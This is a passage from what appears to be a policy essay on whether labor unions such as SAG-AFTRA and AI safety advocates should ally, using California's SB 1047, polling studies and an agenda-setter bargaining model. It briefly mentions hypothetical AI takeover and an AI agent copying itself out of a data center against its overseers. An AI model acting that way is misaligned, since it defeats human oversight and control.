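That same week he expressed doubts about SB 1047 at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", meaning developers who publish their models for anyone to use and modify. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* also reported that he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI and had asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had not decided, and that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call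 was".

On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, under the name Artists for Safe AI. The signers included J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). They thanked Newsom for the replica bills and told him that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about "protecting everyone". For technical authority, they relied on a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies. They wrote, in a passage that Deadline printed, that SB 1047 would bring in "the safeguards these industry insiders are asking for".

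Many signers belonged to SAG-AFTRA. The signers included Drescher; Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator; Joely Fisher, its secretary-treasurer; and 12 members of its national board. But they signed as individuals, and the list also included producers and directors, who sometimes negotiate against actors in contract talks.

The campaign was partly organized from outside Hollywood. In mid-September it used a web page titled *Help spread the word!* to ask "creators and influencers" to post short videos supporting the bill, and offered them talking points, draft scripts and feedback from the bill's sponsors. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support before the artists' letter appeared, though there is no evidence that any of them used a script. The Verge cited an unnamed person in touch with the celebrities, who said that one signer wrote the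 letter and that many had read the whole bill. That person clearly supported the campaign, so the claim that many signers had read the bill deserves some caution.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, one day before his deadline.

### Why SAG-AFTRA joined

The union had already bargained over AI in 2023, when its members struck against the Hollywood studios for 118 days. AI was perhaps the hardest issue to settle. The members won a rule requiring studios to get a performer's informed consent before creating a digital replica and to pay for using it. Jason George, an actor and board member who had been on the negotiating team, told The Verge that actors were "the canaries in the coal mine" and had seen early how much AI would change.

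SAG-AFTRA had earlier praised Newsom for signing AB 602, which let victims of deepfake pornography seek redress, and noted then that many of the victims were its members. SB 1047 would not have helped them. In its letter, the union argued by analogy that its members had already been harmed by a technology that arrived before any rules did, so they had reason to take seriously warnings about the next, larger harm.

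The members varied a good deal in how far they believed those larger warnings. George compared Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely about the technology's risks, to the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. Sean Astin, another actor on the board, sent Newsom a detailed letter of his own. In his video for the bill, the comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", but he thought that the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them.

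The sponsors had argued for the bill in terms that people like Conover could accept. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support it without believing in an AI that wakes up and kills everyone. He said AI could also do more ordinary damage on a huge scale, for instance by helping hackers take down infrastructure. A requirement to test for that damage would be the same whether a supporter feared a rogue machine, a terrorist or a careless company.

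That leaves three explanations for the union's decision, and they don't exclude one another.

Some leaders plainly acted out of conviction. Astin gained nothing visible from writing a long letter about large language models. Drescher talked about humanity while celebrating a bill about actors' contracts, a week before she signed the artists' letter. But conviction doesn't explain the timing well. SB 1047 had been public since February, and the committee analyses included the warnings about weapons and cyberattacks by spring. A union deeply worried about those dangers could have registered its support by June, as SEIU did.

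**Solidarity against large technology companies** was the most common theme among the actors, and skeptics and believers could share it. Conover attacked billionaires, Fisher talked about "guardrails on Big Tech", and the artists asked Newsom not to govern for "a few Silicon Valley giants". When the Assembly passed the bill, Olle also said in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that "Big Tech has run roughshod over safety". Actors also had new grievances against OpenAI, which had been accused earlier in 2024 of copying Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT and was now lobbying against SB 1047.

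Sending the governor a letter was an easy way for SAG-AFTRA to earn goodwill. It took little effort, and according to the bill's sponsors, 77 percent of California voters supported the bill. The Verge's reporter thought that SAG-AFTRA and the women's groups saw "strategic value" in joining the coalition. The union may have hoped that AI safety groups would support a replica or copyright bill in return, but there is no sign that anyone promised this.

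No other Hollywood union took part, although a letter would have taken them just as little effort. The small effort required can explain why SAG-AFTRA did no more than it did, but not why it acted when the others stayed silent. The Writers Guild, like SAG-AFTRA, had struck over AI in 2023. Other entertainment unions had joined SAG-AFTRA in Albany in May 2024 to support three New York bills on AI in film and television, according to SAG-AFTRA, so they were willing to lobby on AI when their members' work was at stake. SAG-AFTRA differed from them in two ways that probably mattered. The technology copied its members' faces and voices, and several of its leaders cared personally about this bill. Shared hostility to the technology companies then gave those leaders common ground with members who doubted the catastrophic scenarios.

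### Was the union a bootlegger?

The three tests of the bootlegger reading are whether the bill contained the material benefits the union wanted, whether the union shaped the text, and whether it would have joined the coalition with nothing to gain.

SB 1047 contained no protection against job loss, no duty to bargain and no rule about replicas. Its whistleblower clause covered people who worked for AI developers, not actors. The bill was badly designed for slowing the tools that replace performers, though one could argue that any burden on developers slows them. A video model that put every background actor in California out of work would have passed the bill's tests, as long as it couldn't help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

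There is no record of the union shaping the text either. The Assembly committee rewrote much of the bill in June. It removed an exemption that let developers certify their own models as harmless, and it required outside audits from 2028. Later amendments addressed complaints from Anthropic, which then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic, an AI developer that expected to be covered by the bill, therefore had the clearest influence of any private party on the final text. That is closer to the pattern that worried Andreessen than anything a union did, although Anthropic was asking for a milder bill and other large developers still opposed it.

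The dates rule out SAG-AFTRA as a source of the amendments, but not every union. SEIU California had declared its support before the amendments of June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22, and the Iron Workers had done so even earlier, so either union could have asked Wiener for changes.

On the third test, the union joined without a visible gain. It might have been trading favors with Wiener, but it hardly needed votes for its own bills. AB 1836 had cleared its committee without opposition, and only one senator had voted against AB 2602. Both bills had passed the Legislature before the union wrote to Newsom about SB 1047.

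The union's own two bills still needed Governor Newsom's signature. If SAG-AFTRA had cared only about those bills, it would have had some reason not to press him on SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI were fighting. But it wrote to him about SB 1047 eight days before he signed them. The bigger push came a week after he signed, when annoying him could no longer put the union's bills at risk. The timing could reflect caution, but Newsom's September 30 deadline for SB 1047 explains it equally well.

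AB 2602 is a useful comparison because it has the opposite results on the first two tests. The union sponsored the bill, which protected members' work and made union representation one of two ways for a performer to validly agree to a digital replica. Even so, the word "bootlegger" doesn't fit well for a performer who wants a say over copies of her own face.

Yandle's theory correctly predicts one part of SAG-AFTRA's behavior. Under the theory, groups with money at stake work on the details of a rule, and the union sponsored and testified for the bills that affected its members' pay. For SB 1047, the union sent a letter, and some famous members volunteered their time. This is roughly how Yandle describes a Baptist, since the union supported the bill on principle but put little effort into it.

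### What the support achieved

SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 after both houses of the Legislature had passed it, so its support could only have influenced Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with the actors' arguments. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not what they could do or where people used them. He wrote that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, while the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Astin had praised the bill's focus on large models, telling the governor that it was needed because no other bill regulated the largest ones.

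In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He didn't mention unions or artists, and he mentioned workforce disruption only once, in a list of current risks that other bills addressed. The message was a public defense of his decision, so it doesn't include everything that influenced him. For example, it omits the concern about open-source developers that he had raised at the Salesforce conference.

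The Verge's unnamed contact said that some of the artists felt "Newsom has played them". They suspected that he had signed the replica bills with great fanfare so that the public would think he had signed every AI bill Hollywood cared about, and that he would then veto the "big one". Others still trusted him to sign it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days later.

There is much less evidence about Newsom's motive. He did use his other signatures to defend the veto, writing in the veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks posed by AI" within 30 days. But the union's replica bills had passed almost unopposed, and he had good reasons to sign them. It seems likely that he would have done so even without SB 1047. The union's success on its own bills may still have made the veto easier to defend, even if no one planned it.

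It is unclear whether the campaign influenced Newsom at all, because no similar bill from that session reached him without Hollywood's help. He had voiced his doubts before the artists wrote and held to them afterwards, which suggests that the artists didn't change his mind. They may have made him more careful to promise further action. On the day of the veto, he asked a group of researchers to propose new rules, according to Fortune (2024). The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. He could as easily have done that to satisfy Wiener, the AI researchers who backed the bill, or nobody in particular. Letters between his office and the union, or an account from his staff, would be much better evidence than the order of events.

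Although SB 1047 was vetoed, its sponsors gained publicity. By the day of the veto, they counted more than 180 artists among their supporters and reported that over 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September. Wiener said that leaders "from Hollywood to women's groups" had started speaking out about AI. But the Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) introduced SB 1047 as a third bill after two against deepfakes, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for another measure to protect celebrities.

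The veto did no visible damage to the union's relations with Newsom. In October 2025 Astin, by then president of SAG-AFTRA, and Crabtree-Ireland publicly thanked the governor for signing SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reported. While Wiener returned to catastrophic risk that year with SB 53, the union sponsored AB 412, a bill that would make developers list the copyrighted works they use to train AI. The union's members had already won the rules they need most in a contract, by striking, and in March 2026 Crabtree-Ireland told an AFL-CIO meeting that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Fortune (2026).

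## The arguments in each camp for and against joining

SAG-AFTRA could support SB 1047 just by sending a letter. A standing alliance would require more of unions and safety advocates, because each camp would have to spend money and call in political favors for the other's bills. Writers on both sides have argued over whether that would be worthwhile.

### Why safety advocates want unions

Safety advocates have few voters behind them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when the public doesn't think much about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, which in Washington in 2025 favored the technology companies. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that warnings of extinction can engage the public, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience that resembles an AI takeover.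 They recommend that campaigners start with harms people already recognize, such as losing a job. Campaigners could then turn the public pressure into general rules on testing, audits and liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risk.

Their model is environmental policy, where people with separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to support a common agenda. They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and they took the psychology from research on other subjects without testing it on AI. Environmentalists' alliance with the miners is a less encouraging precedent, because it produced the needlessly expensive coal-scrubber rule.

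Workers also seem to trust unions on AI more than they trust politicians. In April 2026, the AFL-CIO and a polling firm, David Binder Research, asked 1,588 workers who would best protect workers from AI. According to The Guardian's *US Workers Overwhelmingly Support Union-Backed Policies on AI, Poll Says* (2026), 38 percent chose unions, 17 percent Democrats, 10 percent Republicans and 6 percent employers. But workers who trust unions on layoffs may not care about their views on other AI risks, such as pathogens.

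The Transformer newsletter's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the tactical argument that present economic worries may be the "gateway" to discussing catastrophic risk. "These are the things that people are feeling right now," said Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions at a political advocacy group.

*Unions for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety advocates discuss strategy, proposes instead to unionize the engineers and data scientists who build AI. Because companies can't easily replace them, such a union could demand a pause at several developers at once, without a new law. It would first have to recruit those engineers, many of whom presumably own shares in the company they would be slowing down.

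### Job loss as a safety problem

In the arguments so far, unions are a means to an end. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) claims that job loss is itself a safety problem, and that safety advocates should therefore work on it even if unions helped them with nothing else.

The central step in their argument comes from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who described a "gradual disempowerment" in which people slowly lose influence without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies now have to listen to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies, and a strike would threaten nobody. People could still vote, but they would have fewer ways to make anyone respect the result.

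Hazra and her coauthors expect the objection that safety work should stick to catastrophes, where the stakes are highest. They answer with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms wear down a society's institutions. They count falling shared prosperity, damaged learning and unequal access to AI among the harms that could accumulate.

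Their evidence covers only the beginning of this chain. The research they cite found a 21 percent drop in online freelance postings for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and a 17 percent drop in postings for image creation after image generators appeared. Those losses hurt freelancers, but they fall far short of showing that the public can no longer influence its government. The rest of the chain is argument, though it may still be right. Waiting for proof of disempowerment would be a poor plan, since by then the public might be unable to reverse it.

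A reader replying to an opinion piece in Transformer objected that loss of control "certainly isn't" an extension of job displacement, because it involves an AI acting against its overseers. This seems right about that kind of danger, since retraining programs would not stop an AI agent from copying itself out of a data center. But Kulveit's slower scenario doesn't require a disobedient AI, so the objection doesn't rule it out.

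The recommendations in Hazra and colleagues are a bigger obstacle to an alliance, because a safety group could accept their whole account of the problem and still reject much of what they propose. They want better unemployment insurance, retraining, watermarks on AI-generated content and royalties for people whose work trains the models. None of these measures would show whether a model can help build a weapon. They also want researchers to concentrate on AI with open data and open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many safety advocates oppose publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, because anyone can then strip out the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. Hazra and her coauthors also doubt that slowing AI down would work, since development might move elsewhere.

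Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, ask safety advocates to "direct funding and advocacy" to a collective-bargaining agenda. The bargaining would be over data, not wages. Journalists, researchers, artists and other people who produce information would pool their data and appoint a trusted organization to negotiate with AI companies. The companies would have to agree to terms such as payment, reporting duties and limits on what they build with the data.

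The case for organizing data producers starts with the fact that information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. AI makes it easier to extract value from public information, and those with the most capital can do the most with what they extract. Vincent and his coauthors fear that investors will respond by pooling ever more capital under ever fewer decision makers, ending in what they call a "capital singularity". They think the winner of such a race would have had to ignore safety along the way. Organized data producers would slow the race, because even the richest company would need their consent.

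They add that outsiders need private data to test AI systems properly, because a model may do well on a test only because it has already seen the answers. Guilds or public bodies could keep some information out of training and use it to check what a model can really do. A safety group could use that part of the proposal right away, even if it doesn't believe in a capital singularity.

The wider proposal is harder to accept as a defense against catastrophe. A developer that pays fairly for its data can still train a dangerous model. The largest developers can also best afford to pay, so licensing might strengthen their position against smaller rivals, as Andreessen predicted safety rules would. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to promise that data producers can bargain together without breaking antitrust law, but they concede in a footnote that collective action by labor could also create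 "labor cartel" conditions that are unhealthy for markets. A union of screenwriters or journalists might benefit from the plan, but warehouse workers would gain much less, since their main complaint is about the software that manages them.

### Why some safety advocates would stay out

In early 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, set out the risks for safety advocates in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*. He predicts that jobs will crowd other subjects out of AI politics, because voters notice unemployment and vote on it, and politicians are experienced at promising to protect jobs. He points to the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, where executives predicted enormous changes to science but reporters kept asking about employment.

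Leicht thinks safety advocates could ally with the people whose livelihoods AI threatens, ally with the technologists who want to build it, or stay neutral, and he doesn't choose between these options. He cites SB 1047 and SAG-AFTRA as a precedent for an alliance with threatened workers. Such an alliance might benefit from public anger, but it would make it much harder to win support for safety policy from pro-technology Republicans such as David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Staying neutral also has a drawback, because expensive policies need a politician who will fight for them. Neutrality is difficult to maintain as well, since opponents can point to any one group's alliance as proof that the whole movement has taken sides.

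Some evidence counts against the worry about partisanship. AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, a press release on the April survey, reports gaps of only 3 to 6 points between Democrats and Republicans on transparency, human oversight and a voice for workers. The federation has also tried to keep some distance from the parties. It didn't invite potential 2028 presidential candidates to its June convention, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), and union leaders there criticized both parties. Chrissy Lynch, who heads the Massachusetts federation, called an executive order on AI by Newsom, a Democrat, "not helpful" because it offered more research instead of action.

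But voters can agree on a policy while one party benefits from campaigning on it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on survey experiments with more than a thousand short videos, made between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. A Republican legislator who saw those results would have good reason to treat a joint campaign on AI and jobs as a Democratic one. That would hurt safety groups most in Congress and in Republican states, and much less in Sacramento.

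An older fear is that rules on workplace software will replace rules on dangerous models. Transformer describes a long-standing worry among safety advocates that other people's concerns could push catastrophic risk out of legislation altogether. Trippenbach and colleagues, who favor starting from everyday harms, admit that such campaigns could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. A governor who has signed several popular AI bills can say he has already acted, roughly as Newsom did in his SB 1047 veto message. But a law on outside audits or whistleblowers creates officials and procedures that a later safety law can use. Whether these laws displace safety rules or support them depends a good deal on how they are drafted.

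Safety advocates could also lose credibility if they tied themselves to forecasts of job losses that didn't come true. One video script in the Blue Rose slides opens with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. At a union event in April 2026, Senator Sanders predicted that millions of driving jobs would be lost within a decade if nobody resists, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Earlier waves of automation created occupations that nobody had foreseen, which supports economists who expect less disruption. If employment holds up, AI companies will quote the failed forecasts against everyone who allied with the forecasters, including people who warned only about pathogens. A safety group can limit this risk by supporting measures that make sense at any level of unemployment and making no job forecasts itself.

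According to Leicht, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the politics of jobs hardly matters compared with the scale of the effects of AI that surpasses humans. Leicht replies that politics will determine which safety policies are feasible before such systems arrive. Leicht's argument is stronger, at least for anyone trying to pass a law.

### The unions' case against talk of catastrophe

Many unions at first saw warnings of catastrophe as a distraction. On October 30, 2023, two days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organizations and individuals published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. According to the TUC, the signatories included the AFL-CIO, the European and international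 union confederations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

The signers called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about the remote "existential risks" of frontier systems, and said the companies behind those systems were now trying to shape the rules. Millions of people were already being harmed, they wrote, citing "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing and the squeeze on artists and small businesses.

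In much of the letter, the signers complained that the government had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) led with the same point. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, also publicized the letter. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, objected to leaving decisions about AI to "tech bros and politicians" alone.

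The signers wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and they didn't call catastrophic risk imaginary. Trippenbach and his coauthors made a similar argument from the safety side two years later, though the TUC and its allies cared about the present harms for their own sake.

Some critics go further and say that talk of catastrophe flatters the companies, because a developer that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power, and can present itself as the only party able to manage the danger. Researchers had made similar complaints. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, disputes the editorial, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before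 people can safely ignore it. Both sides can be right, since an unlikely danger may deserve attention and still be useful to a company's publicists.

The charge that safety warnings flatter AI companies has weakened since large developers fought SB 1047, a bill based on those warnings. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have had little reason to oppose a bill that treated its models as powerful.

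The TUC seems to have kept its priorities. In April 2024 it published a draft AI bill that would have regulated how employers use AI to hire, manage and dismiss people. The AFL-CIO, the most important American signer of the earlier letter, has changed more, though mainly in whom it works with. By 2026 it was signing a letter to Congress alongside AI safety groups, but that letter was about workers.

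### What unions could gain

Unions and safety advocates both want someone outside the AI companies to have power over those companies. According to Axios, in April 2026 Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers asked Congress and the administration to keep people in control of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". A safety advocate worried about an AI takeover could have made the same request. Hazra and colleagues encourage workers to ally with advocacy groups because otherwise the large developers will do most of the lobbying on AI.

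Joining would also give a union some practical help. If a developer has to publish test results for its model, a nurses' union can use them when a hospital wants to install a system built on that model. Safety groups employ people who can read such documents, and few unions do.

A union leader still has to explain the alliance to the members. Someone facing a layoff might reasonably ask why the union's lobbyist spent the week on pathogen tests. AI companies can also offer unions things that safety groups can't. Axios noted that the auto workers' president, Shawn Fain, wants a 32-hour work week and that this might be common ground with some AI leaders. Other unions have partnered with AI companies. A union that hopes to bargain with a developer has some reason not to campaign for a law the developer opposes.

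### Do job fears raise concern about catastrophe?

Both camps make testable claims about the public. Safety advocates who want to join hope that people who worry about their jobs will come to worry about catastrophe as well, while the signers of the 2023 letter feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms. The closest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024. On job fears more generally, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that seven in ten American adults expected AI to cut jobs.

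| Source | Who ran it | Sample | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Two political scientists at the University of Zurich | 10,800 people in the U.S. and Britain, February to June 2024 | Views of AI risks after reading headlines | Headlines about catastrophe did not consistently lower concern about present harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Staff of the Seismic Foundation and two partner organizations | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 | Which of 18 messages would most move people to act | Jobs came first and existential risk last |
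| Blue Rose Research | A research firm that names no client | 8,559 Americans in January 2026 and 6,594 in March | Views of smarter-than-human AI, and worries about jobs | 69 percent expected such AI to be mostly harmful, and 79 percent feared the government had no plan for job losses |
| AFL-CIO | The federation, with David Binder Research | 1,588 workers, April 2026 | Support for the federation's AI principles | More than 90 percent favored most of them |

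Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Reading about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It had a small and inconsistent effect on their views of present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). They found no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

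That is fairly good news for a coalition, since a union can ally with people who warn of catastrophe without making the public forget about layoffs. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, uses the result to presume that claims of distraction are false in general. That goes too far, because five headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage, and the experiment measured individuals' opinions, not how a legislature spent its time.

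It also leaves the safety advocates' hope mostly untested. Some participants read about present harms, but the published analysis concentrates on the effects of the catastrophe headlines. The present harms included bias and misinformation as well as job losses, so even an analysis of the effects of reading about them wouldn't isolate fear of unemployment.

Trippenbach and his coauthors come closer to the subject of jobs but ask a different question. They showed each person 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs can only rank higher if others rank lower, whatever people think of catastrophe, so the study can't show whether hearing about layoffs makes anyone more or less afraid of a rogue AI. The Seismic Foundation also wants to mobilize the public against AI risks, though its staff had no obvious reason to want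 existential risk to come last.

Two of their lesser findings deserve more attention than the ranking. The first is that people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as political, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Unions try to change that belief, which may be a better reason for an alliance than the size of their membership. The second finding is that messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. SB 1047 was largely about weapons and cyberattacks, so a safety group could have campaigned for it honestly without mentioning extinction or jobs.

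Blue Rose found that many people fear job loss and many fear very advanced AI, but it put the two questions to different samples, so its results don't show whether the same people have both fears, or whether one causes the other. The firm asked whether AI that "became more intelligent than humans" would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people. Someone could easily answer "harmful" because they expect such an AI to take their job. AI also ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue over the past year.

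The AFL-CIO's poll is the least useful here because the published findings include no question on catastrophe and the federation was testing its own program. The Guardian reported that 95 percent of respondents wanted a human to make the final decision on matters affecting individual workers, and that 92 percent supported guardrails against harmful uses of AI at work. Few people are likely to favor harmful uses, and respondents might have been less united if the questions had mentioned higher prices or slower hiring.

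None of these studies randomly assigned people to read about AI layoffs and then measured their views on catastrophic risk, so it is unclear whether job fears help or hurt the safety cause. A good experiment would also make people choose between a law on layoff notices and a law on testing frontier models, because most people can worry about both issues but legislators can sponsor only a limited number of bills.

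## How sharing a bill changes what is in it

When a union and a safety group back the same bill, somebody has to decide how much of it will protect jobs and how much will prevent catastrophes. The split depends mostly on who drafts the bill and on what each side could get without the other.

### The power of a take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a drafter can gain when everyone else can only accept or reject the draft. In their main example, a school superintendent proposes a budget and local residents vote on it. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback budget set by a rule the superintendent can't change. She wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because she believes in the schools.

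Suppose the voter in the middle most wants a budget of $10 million and minds overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is $7 million, she will accept anything up to $13 million, so the superintendent proposes $13 million. If the fallback is $4 million, she will accept up to $16 million. Two rival proposers competing for her vote would end up near $10 million. But only the superintendent can make a proposal, so the voter can't hold out for a better one.

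The superintendent therefore gains when the fallback gets worse for the voters. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if an official can levy some tax without asking them, because she can then no longer threaten them with having no school budget. In Oregon, the fallback depended on what each district had spent in 1916, so the model predicts that districts with similar voters would approve quite different budgets.

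In a coalition, one camp drafts the bill, and its ally can either support that bill or fall back on whatever it could win with a bill of its own.

### An example with two goals

Suppose a bill contains s units of safety rules and j units of job protection. Developers and employers oppose it with a force of 2s + 3j, so they resist a unit of job protection more than a unit of safety rules. The bill passes if this opposition does not exceed the strength of its backers, meaning their combined votes, money and lobbying. Safety groups care only about s, and unions only about j. Each camp accepts a shared bill if it gets at least as much as it could get alone. All the numbers here are invented.

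Alone, safety groups have a strength of 12 and can pass s = 6, since 2 × 6 = 12. Unions have a strength of 6 and can pass j = 2, since 3 × 2 = 6.

Together, the unions and safety groups might have a strength of 20, slightly more than their separate strengths combined (18), if legislators take a broad coalition as a sign that a bill can pass. If the safety groups draft the bill, they offer the unions exactly 2 units of job protection, which uses 6 of the 20 and leaves enough for 7 units of safety rules. If the unions draft it, they offer the safety groups exactly 6 units of safety rules, which uses 12 and leaves enough for 2.67 units of job protection. Either way, the drafter gets the whole surplus, and the ally gets only what it could have had alone.

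Forming a coalition can also weaken both camps. Hospital chains and retailers have little reason to fight a bill on frontier models, but adding a rule on layoffs may lead them to join the developers in lobbying against it. Suppose this reduces the coalition's joint strength to 16. Matching the two separate bills would take 2 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 18, so no shared bill can leave both camps as well off as before.

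These results assume each camp could be sure of passing its own bill. Suppose instead the unions expect the governor to veto theirs half the time, and value an even chance of 2 units as much as 1 certain unit. Safety groups can then offer them j = 1 and keep the rest. With a joint strength of 20, that leaves enough for s = 8.5. Even a joint strength of 16 allows s = 6.5, so a shared bill becomes worthwhile again.

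| Arrangement | Joint strength | Safety rules (s) | Job protection (j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bills | None | 6 | 2 |
| Shared bill, safety groups draft | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Shared bill, unions draft | 20 | 6 | 2.67 |
| Shared bill, safety groups draft, unions' own bill has an even chance | 20 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Shared bill, both separate bills certain to pass | 16 | No bill gives at least 6 | and at least 2 |
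| Shared bill, safety groups draft, unions' own bill has an even chance | 16 | 6.5 | 1 |

The example suggests that a union should develop a credible bill of its own before it discusses a shared one. Newsom's two vetoes of the driverless truck bill probably weakened the Teamsters' position, because each veto made a promise to pass that bill alone less credible.

### What the model leaves out

Romer and Rosenthal left logrolling, coalition building, repeated dealing and uncertainty out of their model so they could study agenda control by itself. Rosenthal later wrote, in *The Setter Model* (2012), that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

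Uncertainty is probably the biggest omission for AI bills. A real drafter has to guess how hard employers will fight and how little the ally will accept. If safety groups offer 1 unit of job protection to a union that could have won 2 alone, they may lose the union's support. The ally can also misjudge the drafter. Lupia (1992) studied voters who are unsure what the agenda setter wants but can rely on credible endorsements. Similarly, a union member who can't evaluate a clause on pathogen tests may look at whether her union supports the bill.

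Reputation limits how much of the surplus the drafter can take. The California federation lobbies in every session, so a safety group that kept the whole surplus one year might not get the federation's help the next. Two groups that expect to work together for years might split the surplus evenly, which in the example gives s = 6.5 and j = 2.33.

The drafter of a California bill doesn't have the last word either, since legislators can rewrite it, as they did with SB 1047. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each one to the result of the previous vote. She gets her favorite outcome from any starting point, even though legislators anticipate what she will do and she can't commit to later proposals. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds when policies can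 vary in many ways. But this setter controls every proposal, while an outside sponsor controls little after the bill is introduced.

The example also treats the camps' strength as fixed, although they may learn from each other while they write. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) models two advocates who can develop proposals jointly or separately. Working jointly requires compromise, but it reduces competition between them and can make better use of what they know. A safety group knows how to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, and a nurses' union knows what happens when a hospital installs one. A clause on reporting failures could be better if both wrote it, without either camp having to give anything up.

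### A safety bill with something added

A bill can widen its coalition by adding a benefit that doesn't compete with its main rules. SB 1047 did this with CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster. At a committee hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Senator Wiener said the cluster would be used to research how to deploy large AI models safely and to give smaller startups, researchers and community groups access to computing power. As it stood that April, the bill also required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish transparent prices and avoid price discrimination.

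CalCompute, the bill's computing cluster, appealed to people who worried more about monopoly than about weapons. Testifying for the cluster, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action contrasted the 350,000 specialized chips Meta planned to buy with the 68 that Stanford's main AI laboratory owned. Her organization may have sponsored the bill mainly for the cluster, or the sponsors may just have divided the subjects among their witnesses to save time.

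The cluster let Wiener present SB 1047 as a bill for innovation as well as safety, but there is little sign that it won votes at that hearing. Scott Wilk, the committee's vice chair, had abstained in an earlier committee because he didn't understand much of the subject. At this hearing he promised his vote, saying he would rather err on the side of safety than innovation. None of the senators who spoke after the testimony mentioned the cluster.

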